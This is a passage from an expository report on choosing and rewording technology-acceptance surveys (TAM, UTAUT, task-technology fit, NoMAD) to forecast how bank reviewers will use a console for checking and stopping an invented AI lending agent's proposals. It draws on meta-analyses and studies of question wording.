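A manager who reads that a model explains 70 percent of the variance in people's intentions to use a tool can expect about 40 percent from a survey before launch. In the first sample, intentions just after training had a standard deviation of 1.44 on the seven-point scale. With that spread, a model that explains 70 percent of the variance would typically miss a person's stated intention by about 0.8 points, and one that explains 40 percent by about 1.1. For logged use, rather than stated intention, the direct-effects model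 explained 36 to 39 percent of the variance.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can show whether the 2003 findings were typical. Dwivedi, Rana and colleagues (2017) combined 162 studies in *Re-examining the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*. They left out the moderators, partly because few studies had reported them, and found that the basic model explained 38 percent of the variance in intention and 21 percent in use. The path coefficients to intention were 0.32 for performance expectancy, 0.27 for effort expectancy and 0.17 for social influence.

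The revised model restored attitude, which the 2003 paper had dropped as redundant. This raised the variance explained to 45 percent for intention and 27 percent for use. The path coefficient to use was 0.37 for attitude and only 0.12 for intention. For an oversight tool, this is a reason to ask reviewers whether they think using the console is a good idea. A reviewer can think so even if the console slows her down.

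The result needs some caution because the same data both suggested the path from attitude to use and supported it. The path wasn't in the model that Dwivedi and colleagues had proposed. They added it, along with two others, after a statistical procedure indicated that it would improve the fit. In *The Meta-analysis based Modified Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology Model*, Sadiq, Elias and Mohamed (2026) reviewed 36 later studies that used the revised model. Only seven had tested the path from attitude to use, and six of those found a significant effect. The path from attitude to intention, which is easier to study because the same questionnaire measures both, had been tested in 29.

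The largest meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)* by Blut, Chong and colleagues, covers 1,935 samples and 737,112 users in 77 countries. UTAUT2, the consumer version, explained 63.2 percent of the variance in intention and 36.2 percent in use. Blut and colleagues considered 32 possible additions and kept the four that explained the most: compatibility (how well the technology fits a person's needs and ways of doing things), education, personal innovativeness (willingness to try new technology) and cost. The revised model explained 74.1 percent of the variance in intention and 47.2 percent in use.

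The bank could not reproduce those figures before launch. The two strongest predictors of intention in the revised model were compatibility, at 0.62, and habit, at 0.59, but staff cannot form a habit of using the console before it exists. Compatibility is more promising, because reviewers could judge after a demonstration whether the console fits the way they work. The 2003 paper counted compatibility as part of facilitating conditions, but it seems worth measuring separately for a tool that interrupts people's other work.

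The revised model also has some odd coefficients. Intention and use correlate at 0.50, yet the path from intention to use is −0.17. Taken literally, this would mean that people with stronger intentions to use a system use it less than others with the same habits and the same scores on the other predictors. A more likely explanation is that the predictors overlap too much for the model to separate their effects. The correlations also came from different sets of studies, with 907 samples for performance expectancy and intention but only 43 for habit and intention. Copying these coefficients into a forecast would be unwise.

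The simple correlations are more useful, especially their spread. Among employees, performance expectancy had an average correlation of 0.43 with use across 102 samples. But Blut and colleagues estimated that the true correlation ranges from 0.12 to 0.73 across the middle 80 percent of settings. Performance expectancy explains about 1 percent of the variance in use at the low end of that range and about 53 percent at the high end. A bank cannot know in advance where in the range it will be.

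Compulsory use might explain some of the spread, but Blut and colleagues couldn't test this because most studies didn't report how voluntary use was. They had expected weaker effects for employees than for consumers, partly because employers often mandate systems, but found little difference. That doesn't settle whether compulsion matters, because many employees can ignore the software they are given.

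### Extending the models to AI

Researchers usually extend UTAUT. Dwivedi and colleagues found that about three quarters of the UTAUT studies they reviewed added constructs from outside the model. The 36 studies that Sadiq and colleagues reviewed added 43 different variables, including grievance procedures, Islamic religiosity and environmental concern. Trust was the most common, in 13 studies, followed by anxiety in seven.

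Venkatesh's *Adoption and Use of AI Tools* (2022) proposes a more orderly way to extend UTAUT. It sets out a research agenda for studying why employees do or don't adopt AI, and groups the possible additions into characteristics of the individual, the technology and the environment, along with interventions an employer could try. The list can help the bank decide which constructs to consider, but the paper doesn't provide coefficients for the bank's forecast.

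In *Understanding Managers' Attitudes and Behavioral Intentions towards Using Artificial Intelligence for Organizational Decision-Making* (2021), Cao, Duan and colleagues surveyed 269 UK managers to test a model that combines reasons to accept AI with reasons to avoid it, such as seeing it as a threat. This approach also suits oversight tools. A reviewer may find the console useful and still avoid the stop button because each stop invites an argument with her manager, and a questionnaire that covers only benefits would miss this. But the study measured managers' intention to use AI in their own decisions, so it doesn't show whether such fears change what people do with a tool for supervising AI.

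None of the 36 systems that Sadiq and colleagues list is an AI oversight tool as defined here. Mobile payment was the most common subject. The closest were intelligent maintenance systems in industry and AI for managing customer relationships. The review covers only one branch of UTAUT research, so a study of an oversight tool may exist elsewhere, but the bank shouldn't count on finding coefficients it can reuse.

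Trust would be a risky construct to borrow from another study. In a study of mobile payments, people who trust the system should use it more. The bank's reviewers deal with two systems, the agent and the console. A reviewer who trusts the agent has less reason to open the payslip, while one who distrusts it may check everything. Trust in the console probably increases use, because a reviewer won't bother with a stop button she thinks does nothing. A single score for "trust in the system" would mix two effects that might cancel out. If the bank adds trust to its model, it needs separate questions about the agent and the console.

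### What intention and usefulness leave out

Richard Bagozzi, who had helped to test TAM in 1989, later criticised it sharply. In *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007), he argued that researchers had accepted the link between intention and behaviour far too readily. People usually use a technology to reach some further goal, and after forming an intention they still have to plan, remember, get past obstacles and resist easier alternatives. Acceptance models represent all of this with a single arrow from intention to behaviour. He also objected that UTAUT needed 41 variables to predict intention and still didn't coherently explain how people decide.

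This objection is strong for oversight tools because the effort never ends. Someone who switches to a new word processor has to overcome her reluctance for a week or two, but a reviewer at the invented bank has to decide to open the payslip for every proposal, even when the previous 39 that month were fine. Two reviewers with identical intentions might behave quite differently if one has a fixed routine of opening the payslip before she reads the agent's summary and the other relies on remembering to open it.

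Bagozzi's other main complaint was that the models treat adoption as an individual decision, although people often decide as members of a group. Suppose one of the bank's teams agrees that nobody opens files on Friday afternoons, when the queue is longest. UTAUT would record this, at best, as each person's impression of what others expect, because it has no construct for what the team has agreed to do together. The bank might then send reminders to twenty individuals when it should talk to the team about its Friday queue.

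Benbasat and Barki raised a more practical objection in 2007. They argued that study after study had confirmed that perceived usefulness matters, but few had investigated what makes a system useful. If the bank's reviewers rate the console's usefulness at 2.8 out of 7, the head of operations learns that there is a problem but not how to fix it. The payslips may be out of date, or the console may be fine and the workload impossible. Benbasat and Barki also thought that TAM had drawn attention away from what people do after adopting a system, such as learning it and adapting it to their work.

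In *Dead or Alive? The Development, Trajectory and Future of Technology Adoption Research* (2007), Venkatesh, Davis and Morris defended technology adoption research by comparing it with two older fields, the theory of planned behaviour and job satisfaction. They concluded that it had made excellent progress. A theory that has held up in many settings is worth having, and researchers can build on it by studying interventions and the conditions under which its effects change. Later evidence supports part of this defence. In the meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues, performance expectancy had an average correlation of 0.64 with intention across 907 samples, and few findings about behaviour at work have been repeated so often.

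But repeating that finding doesn't answer either objection. Bagozzi's objection is about what happens after people form an intention, and Benbasat and Barki's is about what comes before they judge a system useful. The defenders have also conceded a good deal. The 2003 paper had already called acceptance theories "notably weak in providing prescriptive guidance to designers", and had noted evidence that sustained use may be an automatic routine involving little deliberation. Blut and colleagues, who include Venkatesh, agree in principle with calls to stop work on UTAUT in its original form, but they want to keep a revised version. They argue that most researchers never tested the original properly because they left out its moderators.

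The bank can easily act on some of this by also measuring behavioural expectation, a person's own estimate of how likely they are to do something. Venkatesh and colleagues suggested this measure because it allows for obstacles that people can foresee. A reviewer might fully intend to open every payslip but expect to manage about half. The bank could learn something about workload from the gap between her two answers that it couldn't learn from either alone.

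### Task-technology fit

Task-technology fit theory addresses a question close to Benbasat and Barki's about what makes a system useful. Fit is how well a task's requirements, the technology's capabilities and the person's abilities match. Goodhue and Thompson set out the theory in *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance* (1995) and tested it on more than 600 people in two companies. They argued that a technology improves performance only if people use it and it fits their tasks. When use is mandatory, performance depends more on fit and less on how much people use the technology.

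The theory therefore suits a compulsory tool. It also treats performance as the final outcome, which is closer than hours of use to catching faulty proposals. Goodhue and Thompson's measure covered eight aspects of fit: data quality, ease of locating data, authorisation to see it, compatibility between data sources, ease of use and training, on-time delivery of scheduled work, system reliability, and relations with the department that runs the systems.

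To apply it, the bank would list the decisions reviewers make and what each one requires, then check whether the console provides it. The table gives three invented examples.

| Decision | What the reviewer needs | What to ask her | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the income figure right? | The payslip for the period that the agent used | Can you find the right payslip when you need it? | Give ten reviewers the same case and time them |
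| Is a lower credit limit justified? | Payment history and the agent's reasons | Do you get enough detail to disagree with the agent? | Include a case where the reasons contradict the history |
| Should this payment go out? | Authority to stop it immediately | Can you stop a payment without asking anyone? | Have her stop one in a training copy of the console |

The last column matters because people can be wrong about fit. A reviewer who has always seen last year's payslip may be satisfied with it. Tests also need fewer people than a survey. If eight out of ten reviewers can't find the right payslip within two minutes, the bank has enough evidence to change the menu without surveying the other 190.

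The theory is weak at explaining whether staff will be motivated to use a tool. A console could supply exactly what every decision requires and still fail because nobody has time to use it properly. The bank should also tie its questions about "fit" to particular decisions, because the term can become as vague as "usefulness" when the questions are general.

### Normalization process theory

Carl May, Tracy Finch and colleagues developed normalization process theory to explain why some new practices in health care become routine while others fade after a trial. They focus on the work that people have to do together to keep a practice going, which they divide into four kinds.

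Coherence is the work of making sense of the practice. At the invented bank, reviewers would need to agree on what the console is for, since some may see it as a way to catch the agent's mistakes and others as a way to give the bank someone to blame. Cognitive participation is the work of getting and keeping people involved, which usually requires a few people to promote the practice. Collective action is the work of carrying it out, including training, dividing tasks, and trusting one another's work. Reflexive monitoring is the work of judging whether the practice is worthwhile and changing it if needed.

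NoMAD, the questionnaire that Finch, May and colleagues built from the theory, has 23 items. Three are general questions about how familiar the practice feels, whether it is currently a normal part of the respondent's work, and whether it will become one. The other 20 are statements to agree or disagree with: four on coherence, four on cognitive participation, seven on collective action and five on reflexive monitoring. They cover, for example, whether staff share an understanding of the practice's purpose, whether it disrupts working relationships, whether management supports it adequately, and whether staff can use feedback to improve it. The bank would put the console's name in each statement. Respondents can mark a statement as not relevant to their role or to the current stage.

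Several of these statements cover matters that an acceptance survey barely addresses. Suppose one team's reviewers all say they understand the console's purpose, but few have heard anything about the effects of their stops. That suggests a specific remedy, such as a monthly report on what happened to the stopped proposals. A low average for performance expectancy might have the same cause but wouldn't show what the cause was.

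Before launch, reviewers can answer most of NoMAD's statements about coherence and some of those about participation, but they can't yet judge whether feedback has improved anything. The full questionnaire makes more sense after two or three months. The bank should also compare answers by team, because a single average could hide the difference between a team that uses the console routinely and one that has stopped using it. If the 200 reviewers work in ten teams, ten averages are enough to show which teams to look at more closely, but too few for a reliable correlation with fault detection.

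NoMAD is not a forecasting equation either. Its developers' validation study tested whether the items relate to one another as the theory implies, not whether high scores lead to good work later. A practice can also become routine without being good. For example, a team in which everyone approves proposals in three seconds might agree that the console is a normal part of their work.

### A rule for choosing

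The choice should depend on what the bank doesn't know and what it could still change:

- If staff are free to ignore the tool and it mainly helps them with their own work, use TAM.
- If colleagues or support are likely to affect use, take UTAUT's four constructs and leave out the moderators unless there are hundreds of people in each group.
- Add a construct only if a high or low score would lead to a different decision.
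- If the tool may not supply what the decisions require, test task-technology fit first.
- If its use depends on how teams organise their work, use NoMAD once they have had time to try it.

The invented bank would test the console with about ten reviewers while the developers could still change it. Just before launch, all 200 reviewers would respond to UTAUT's 19 statements and three more on compatibility. The NoMAD questionnaire would follow about three months later.

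## Writing the questions when the benefit goes to someone else

The standard statements in TAM and UTAUT are about the respondent's own job performance, but the invented bank's console mostly benefits loan applicants and the bank. If the bank only changes "the system" to "the console" in these statements, a low rating may simply mean that the console makes reviewers stop and check, as the bank wants.

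### Who does the work and who benefits

This problem is older than TAM. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, examined expensive software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), such as voice messaging and project management, that had disappointed its makers. His simplest example is a much cheaper feature that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free hour. The manager who calls the meeting saves time, but her subordinates have to keep electronic calendars, which few of them would otherwise do. If they don't, the scheduler treats all their hours as free and books meetings that clash with their other commitments.

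Grudin also explained why companies kept building such products. Managers decide what to build, and they have good intuitions about what helps people like themselves, so they notice the time they would save and overlook the extra work for everyone else. The bank's head of operations could easily make the same mistake, because a monthly count of stopped proposals shows the console's benefit but not the effort of using it.

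If it takes three minutes to read a case file properly, a reviewer who reads all 50 of hers spends two and a half hours a month on them and comes across one faulty proposal on average. Across the bank, that adds up to 500 hours of reading for a chance to stop 200 faults. This may be worthwhile for the bank, but the reviewer loses time for her other work to prevent a mistake that might never have affected her.

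Grudin considered it complicated to order people to do the extra work. Organisations will rewrite job descriptions for a large computer system, but seldom for a single application. He preferred to ensure that every user benefits directly, by adding features, reducing the extra work or rewarding people for it. The bank has to ask about effort and benefit separately to know which of these would help.

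### Rewording the standard statements

Suppose two reviewers try the console for a week and then rate it from 1 to 7 on Davis's six statements about usefulness. One of them opens every payslip. She gives the console 2 each for speeding up her tasks, raising her productivity and making her job easier, 4 for job performance, and 5 each for effectiveness and overall usefulness, an average of 3.3. Her colleague approves everything from the summary screen. He gives it 6 on each of the first three statements, 5 for job performance, 4 for effectiveness and 5 for overall usefulness, an average of 5.3. TAM would predict that he will use the console more, which may be true of how often he logs in but is wrong about how often he opens payslips.

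UTAUT's short scale for performance expectancy is even narrower. Its four statements cover general usefulness, speed, productivity and the chance of a raise, but not the quality of the work. Venkatesh and colleagues had tested a longer list and kept the statements with the highest loadings, meaning those whose answers most closely followed the construct as a whole. They acknowledged that this method could narrow what a scale covers.

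One of the statements they left out was "Using the system improves the quality of the work I do". Its loadings in the three questionnaires were acceptable, between 0.70 and 0.79, but the four statements they kept all had loadings of at least 0.86. Leaving it out probably mattered little for an accounting package, but it may be the most relevant statement on the list for an oversight tool. The bank can borrow it instead of writing a new one.

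The table shows how the bank might reword eight of the standard ideas.

| Original idea | Why it misleads for the bank's console | Reworded statement |
|---|---|---|
| The system is useful in my job | The console may be useful to the bank but not to the reviewer | The console helps me catch proposals that should not go through |
| I finish tasks more quickly | Reading a payslip takes time, so careful reviewers give low scores | I can quickly find the evidence I need to judge a proposal |
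| It raises my productivity | Approving everything produces the most decisions per hour | I make fewer wrong decisions with the console than I would without it |
| It improves my chances of a raise | The bank may reward people for clearing the queue | My manager would give me credit for stopping a faulty proposal |
| It is easy to use | The easiest thing to do is approve | It is easy to check the agent's income figure against the payslip |
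| It is easy to learn | Learning the buttons takes minutes, but learning to recognise a fault may take months | I know what to look for when I check a proposal |
| People who influence me think I should use it | They may only want the reviewer to clear the queue | My team leader would want me to open the payslip even when the queue is long |
| I have the resources to use it | Reviewers may think of a login and a screen, but not of time | I have enough time to read the case file before I decide |

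The statements about intention need the same treatment. "I intend to use the console" is hardly worth including, because nobody can approve a proposal without it. The bank could ask whether the reviewer intends to open the payslip whenever a proposal depends on income. It could also ask for how many of the next 50 proposals she expects to open the case file. Her answer would be in the same units as the log.

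How badly the original wording misleads depends on what people consider their job. An auditor is paid to check accounts, so if she says a program makes her more productive, she may mean it helps her find errors. Afsay, Tahriri and Rezaee (2023), in *A meta-analysis of factors affecting acceptance of information technology in auditing*, combined 88 studies and identified 21 relevant factors. For individual auditors, the most important were facilitating conditions, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Usefulness and subjective norm mattered more in developed countries and in the four largest accounting firms, while ease of use and facilitating conditions mattered more in developing countries and smaller firms.

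This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use acceptance models with people who check things for a living. But audit software usually helps auditors with checks they would have to do anyway, while the console adds a duty to the bank reviewers' other work. If the bank hired a full-time team to catch the agent's mistakes, the auditing results would be a better guide and Davis's statements would need less rewording.

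### Own output, catching errors and protection from blame

A reviewer could find the console useful for at least three reasons: it might help her get through her own work, help her catch the agent's errors, or protect her if a proposal she approved turns out to be wrong. Each reason predicts something different about how she will use the console.

Suppose one team gives the console an average of 2.5 for the team's own output, 6 for catching errors and 3 for protection from blame, and another team gives it 2.5, 3 and 6. Both teams average 3.8 overall, so they would have the same score on a single usefulness scale. But the bank should expect the first team, which thinks the console catches errors, to open more payslips.

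Software for security analysts does help its users with their own work. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals about the use of machine learning in security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts sort through alerts about possible attacks. Of the respondents, 84 percent said that AI had successfully filtered or reduced irrelevant alerts, and one described going from 500 alerts a day to 50. Davis's statements about speed and productivity would make sense to them.

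However, only 19 percent had high trust in the AI's recommendations, and 57 percent had received no formal training in AI. People can evidently value a tool for reducing their workload while doubting its recommendations. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their professional network and didn't test TAM or UTAUT, so the bank can't base a forecast on these percentages. The more important difference is that machine learning reduces the number of alerts analysts handle, whereas the console gives reviewers decisions to make. The bank could narrow that difference by having the console fetch the right payslip automatically, which would give reviewers the kind of direct benefit Grudin recommended.

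Usefulness for catching errors is closest to what the bank cares about, but reviewers have little to base their ratings on. After three months, a typical reviewer would have stopped one or two faulty proposals and probably wouldn't know about any she had missed. Her rating would therefore rest mostly on the training session and what colleagues say about the console. It may still predict whether she bothers to look for errors.

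Protection from blame is a more awkward motive. When a reviewer approves a proposal in the console, the log shows that she followed the procedure, and she can point to that entry if the loan later goes wrong. She gets this benefit with every proposal but has a chance to catch a fault only about once a month, so protection could easily be her strongest reason for intending to use the console. Boughton and Reid found a related concern among security professionals, who need systems whose outputs they can justify in internal reviews or after an incident.

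But if she only wants a record that she made a decision, the quickest way to get one is to click "approve". A high score for protection from blame should then predict that she logs in regularly and clears her queue, but not that she opens the payslips. Ceremonial use is therefore likely. The bank could also log whether she opened the payslip, which would give her a reason to open it but not to read it.

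Fear of blame could also make reviewers stop too much. If the bank investigates every bad loan but never asks about customers it wrongly turned away, a nervous reviewer is safest when she stops anything doubtful. And some reviewers may see the console as a source of blame, because the agent's mistakes used to be the engineers' problem and now have a reviewer's name on them. The bank should therefore ask about each possibility:

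- The console's records would protect me if I approved a proposal that later turned out to be faulty.
- I would get into trouble if I stopped a proposal that turned out to be sound.
- The console makes it more likely that people will blame me for the agent's mistakes.

These predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and the bank can test them after launch by comparing the answers with log-ins, payslip openings and stops. The nearest published survey measured something slightly different. *Artificial intelligence in trauma and emergency surgery* (Dal Mas, Massaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of physicians about AI that supports clinical decisions. The survey ran from November 2021 to August 2022 and received answers from 650 physicians in 72 countries. The analysis covered 624 of them, about three quarters of whom worked in Europe.

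They added two constructs to UTAUT that sound very relevant to oversight. Shared accountability was the belief that surgeons should share responsibility with the AI's manufacturer, its data manager and the people who maintain it. Governance climate covered matters such as privacy and telling patients how a decision was made. Performance expectancy had the largest total effect on intention, at 0.607. Shared accountability had a total effect of 0.287, and governance climate had one of 0.057, too small to distinguish from zero.

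Most of the effect of shared accountability was indirect. Surgeons who favoured sharing responsibility also tended to think AI was more useful, and that path accounts for 0.168 of the total effect of 0.287. Smaller indirect paths account for some of the rest, leaving a direct link with intention of only about 0.08. A single survey can't show which belief came first. Surgeons who already liked AI may have been more willing to share responsibility with the people who make it.

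For the bank, the main limitation is that the statements are about who *should* be responsible. A surgeon might agree with them because she fears a lawsuit or because she thinks it fair, so they don't measure protection from blame. The intention statements, such as one that AI is relevant to clinical decision-making today, were also closer to opinions about AI than to plans. The bank can borrow the topic but should ask what reviewers expect to happen. For example, it could ask them who they think would have to answer for the mistake if the agent misread an income figure and they approved the loan.

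### Easy to approve, hard to check

An approval prompt can score very well on all four of UTAUT's effort expectancy statements because approving is the easiest way to use it.

Reviewers who rate a general statement about ease of use will probably think of approving. In the invented first month, the average reviewer approved about 48 proposals and stopped one or two. Suppose an approval takes one click, while a stop requires choosing a reason, writing a sentence of explanation and confirming. If asked about each task separately, reviewers might rate approving at 6.7 out of 7 for ease, checking the evidence at 3.4 and stopping at 2.9. Their rating of the general statement would mostly reflect the 6.7.

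The general score could also mislead the developers. A button that approves the whole queue would make the console easier to use but the oversight much worse. If the developers instead disabled the approval button until the reviewer had opened the payslip, the ease score might fall even as reviewers became more attentive. The bank should therefore ask separately how easy it is to approve, check and stop a proposal, and try to reduce the differences. If stopping is much harder than approving, some reviewers will approve doubtful proposals just to avoid the form.

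The bank could also include the statement "Using the system takes too much time from my normal duties", which Venkatesh and colleagues tested but left out of UTAUT's short scale. It comes from an older scale for complexity and had loadings between 0.81 and 0.83. Agreement would normally count against a system. For the console, the bank should compare the answers with those on catching errors, since a reviewer may feel that checking takes too long but works. That would be a reason to give her more time or fewer proposals, since another training session would do little for her.

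### When the console also records the reviewer

The bank's best evidence that a reviewer paid attention is whether she opened the payslip and how long she had the case file on her screen. These records also show in detail how she works. If she dislikes the console, she may object to checking the agent or to her team leader timing her. A standard acceptance survey can't distinguish between these objections, so the bank could mistake resistance to surveillance for resistance to oversight.

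Research suggests that the effects of monitoring at work depend on how it is done. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and found that close monitoring, through cameras, data entry and recordings of chats and phone calls, was associated with lower job satisfaction and less emotional commitment to the employer. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organisations that monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect better attitudes from workers. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with higher performance.

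These findings are about job attitudes and performance, so they don't show whether a reviewer would open fewer payslips because the console records her. They do suggest that the bank should tell reviewers what it records and why before it asks them to rate the console. Otherwise, each reviewer will base her answers on whatever kind of monitoring she imagines.

Driver monitoring is a safety technology that watches the person using it. In *Decoding acceptance of driver monitoring systems*, Öztürk, Lehtonen and colleagues surveyed 9,025 car drivers in nine countries in May 2024. The drivers read a description of a system that tracks their gaze and posture while the car drives itself, to judge whether they could take over. They then rated statements about the system's usefulness, its ease of use, their trust in it and their worries about facial images, such as whether the manufacturer might sell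 them or hackers might steal them.

The answers formed two groups, which the researchers called acceptance and concerns, and the two were only weakly correlated (−0.17). On the five-point scales, each extra point of acceptance went with 0.95 points more intention to use the system, while each extra point of concern went with only 0.07 points less. Many drivers could apparently worry about their data and still be willing to use the system. A reviewer at the bank might likewise strongly support checks on the agent but strongly dislike being recorded, and a single score combining the two would make her look indifferent.

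In the driver survey, Öztürk and colleagues dropped the statements that the system would be annoying or distracting because they didn't fit well with the other statements about ease of use. That is normal statistical practice, but annoyance is a large part of the burden of an oversight tool, so the bank would want to keep measuring it even if the statements fit together less well. The acceptance score also included a statement about feeling more comfortable doing other things, such as looking at a phone, with the monitoring on, so a driver who planned to pay less attention would count as more accepting. The bank could make the same mistake by including a statement such as "With the console in place, I can relax about the agent's decisions".

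The small effect of concerns may not carry over to employees. The drivers were rating a system they had only read about, and it would protect their own lives. They worried mostly about companies and hackers, whereas a reviewer's employer can use her data to decide her pay. In actual use, most drivers seem to leave monitoring on. Dealerfloor, a motor trade publication, reports that 87 percent of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners surveyed by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety kept the monitoring system on all or most of the time. But leaving a system on takes no effort, while a reviewer has to decide to look at the evidence every time.

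The bank could measure the effect of surveillance with a small experiment inside the survey. Suppose it hasn't decided whether team leaders will see each reviewer's times or only the team's average. It could describe the first arrangement to 100 randomly chosen reviewers and the second to the other 100, then ask everyone how often they expect to open the case file and how willing they are to use the console. If their ratings vary as much as intentions did just after training in the 2003 UTAUT study, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, so the experiment could detect a large reaction but not a subtle one. Both descriptions must be options the bank is really considering, or it will lose the reviewers' trust before the launch.

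The survey itself can feel like surveillance. The bank needs to match answers with log records later, so the questionnaire can't be fully anonymous. A reviewer who thinks her manager will read her answers has a reason to promise careful checking. An outside researcher could keep the list that links names to answers and give the bank only group results.

### Keeping the original statements as well

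There is a good case for leaving the standard scales alone. Hundreds of studies have used Davis's statements or close variants, and the correlations in the meta-analyses come from questions of that kind. If the bank writes its own questions and gets a low score, it can't tell whether the console is unpopular or the wording is strange. An employer may also unintentionally write questions that make its own software look good.

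The survey of surgeons shows how far rewording can drift from the original construct. In place of effort expectancy, Dal Mas and colleagues measured "perceived diagnostic complexity". One statement was that it is often too complicated to form a complete list of likely diagnoses. This measures how hard a surgeon's work is, not how easy the AI is to use. The researchers developed the statements carefully, starting from earlier scales, asking experienced surgeons to review them and trying them on a small group of clinicians. They also said openly that they had changed the constructs. Even so, the effect on intention, 0.054, cannot be compared with the effect of effort expectancy in other studies.

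Their governance statements have a different weakness. Few surgeons are likely to disagree that patients' privacy is fundamental, and a statement that nearly everyone accepts can't explain why some people intend to use a tool and others don't. The bank would have the same problem with "It is important to check the agent's work". Asking whether a reviewer has time to read the file should produce more varied answers.

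Rewording the standard scales loses the comparison with past studies, as their defenders say, but keeping the words doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. An accountant who says that a system doesn't speed up her work is probably describing a fault, while the careful reviewer who says the same is describing the time it takes to read a payslip. Venkatesh and colleagues also adapted their statements to each system, and changed the tense from future to present once people had started using it.

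The bank can ask both sets of questions. It should put UTAUT's 19 original statements first, changing only the name of the system, so that the new statements can't influence the answers to them. The original statements about speed and productivity then measure how useful the system is for a reviewer's own output. The three statements on compatibility would come next, followed by about 14 new ones: three each on catching errors, blame, the ease of checking and stopping, and being recorded, plus one on time and one on what the team leader wants. At ten seconds each, the 36 statements would take six minutes.

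Using three statements for a topic is worth the extra half-minute because random errors partly cancel out when the bank averages the answers. If answers to any two of the statements correlate at 0.5, the average of all three has a reliability of 0.75. The three statements about blame are an exception. They describe different fears that may not correlate, so the bank should report them separately.

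Before sending out the questionnaire, the bank should ask about ten reviewers to answer it aloud and explain their choices. If several think "faulty" means fraudulent, the bank should change the wording. The bank can then use the full survey to check whether the new questions were worth asking. If the score for catching errors correlates 0.9 with the original performance expectancy score, the two measure nearly the same thing and the bank can drop the new questions next time. If the correlation is 0.4, reviewers distinguish between a tool that helps them and a tool that catches mistakes, and the bank should keep the scores separate in its forecast.

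## Turning survey answers into a forecast of recorded use

Suppose the invented bank's 200 reviewers have answered all 36 statements, and a model based on their beliefs explains 60 percent of the variance in their intentions to open case files. That is a very good fit by the standards of acceptance research, but the head of operations wants to forecast what the console's log will record. Because the beliefs and intentions come from the same questionnaire, part of the fit may come from the wording of the statements and part from people's habits of answering questionnaires, neither of which would help to forecast the log.

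### What the wording can predict without any respondents

Someone who agrees that a tool makes her job easier will usually agree that it is useful in her job, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested the extent of this kind of overlap by trying to rebuild TAM without any survey responses.

They used latent semantic analysis, a technique that infers how closely words are related from the texts they appear in. It starts with a table of which words occur in which documents, then compresses the table so that each word is represented by a list of numbers (500 in this study). Words that appear in similar documents get similar lists, even if they never appear together. Adding up the lists for the words in a questionnaire statement gives a list for the whole statement. The correlation between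 two statements' lists measures how close the statements are in ordinary usage.

One collection of texts had 84,836 articles from four business publications, and the other had 162,929 articles from nine general newspapers. An unrelated project had picked the articles because they mentioned the chief executives of large companies. Gefen and Larsen then added Davis's six statements on usefulness, his six on ease of use and three on intention. In both collections, once they had removed four statements that overlapped with more than one group, the rest fell into the three groups that TAM predicts. Usefulness and ease of use together explained 53 percent of the variance in intention, which is more than TAM usually manages with real people. (The comparison is loose, because the variance here is between the 500 numbers in each list and not between respondents.)

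The word patterns did less well in a second test. Gefen and Larsen used the statements from a 2003 survey about buying books and CDs online, for which correlations between real people's answers were available.

| Variance explained | Real answers | Business articles | Newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from ease of use | 48 percent | 34 percent | 30 percent |
| Intention, from usefulness and ease of use | 67 percent | 2 percent | 0 percent |

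The articles reproduced much of the link between ease of use and usefulness but almost none of the link to intention. Gefen and Larsen also forced the model of the real answers to group the statements exactly as the articles did, which made it fit significantly worse. People's answers therefore contain information beyond the wording of the statements.

This is a warning about one kind of evidence more than a refutation of TAM. Journalists may associate "easy" with "useful" because easy tools often are useful, in which case the word patterns reflect a real relationship. Latent semantic analysis also ignores grammar and word order, so it misses some of what a statement conveys. But if the invented bank's survey answers sort neatly into constructs, and ease of checking correlates with usefulness for catching errors, the bank has learned little about its console, because much the same pattern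 might have appeared if the reviewers had never seen the console.

Newer language models make this easier to check in advance. In *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses*, Lehtonen, Buder-Grondahl and Nordhoff (2025) took a questionnaire on the acceptance of automated driving and turned each statement and each possible response into a sentence. They used a language model to measure how similar the sentences were, then generated synthetic answers from those similarities plus random noise. The synthetic answers had the same factor structure as the human ones, meaning the statements clustered into the same groups. The synthetic answers also showed which relationships between the groups similar wording might have inflated.

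Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, trained a model to predict from the text of survey statements how people's answers to them correlate. In a test on new statements, its predictions correlated with the correlations in human answers at 0.59 for pairs of statements and 0.84 for pairs of whole scales. Researchers could therefore have predicted many survey findings before collecting the data. This doesn't make the human correlations artefacts, because the model had learned from real survey data how people tend to answer.

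The bank could use such a model on its own 36 statements. If the model predicted a correlation of 0.6 between usefulness for catching errors and the intention to open case files, and the reviewers' answers gave 0.62, the bank would learn almost nothing new. A correlation of 0.1 would be much more informative, since it would suggest that reviewers think the console catches errors but have some other reason not to open the files. Small differences mean little, because predictions for pairs of statements were off by 0.17 on average.

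### When the constructs merge

A survey can also fail to separate the constructs at all. *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 103 students at a Thai university right after workshops on a platform for building AI-assisted workflows. The questionnaire had two statements for each of six constructs: performance expectancy, effort expectancy, intention, self-efficacy, enjoyment and output quality.

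The students' answers hardly distinguished between the six constructs. Correlations between constructs ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, and a single factor accounted for 73.1 percent of the variance in the twelve statements. Pyae concluded that the statements measured one general attitude towards the tools under six names. If so, performance expectancy "predicts" intention only because students who liked the tools tended to agree with the statements for both.

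The design probably contributed. Two statements are not many for distinguishing one construct from another, every statement was favourable to the tools, and the students answered them in the same order in one sitting. Pyae accepts that this may have inflated the correlations and treats them as upper limits. A longer questionnaire might have revealed more structure, but the invented bank can't assume that its own would.

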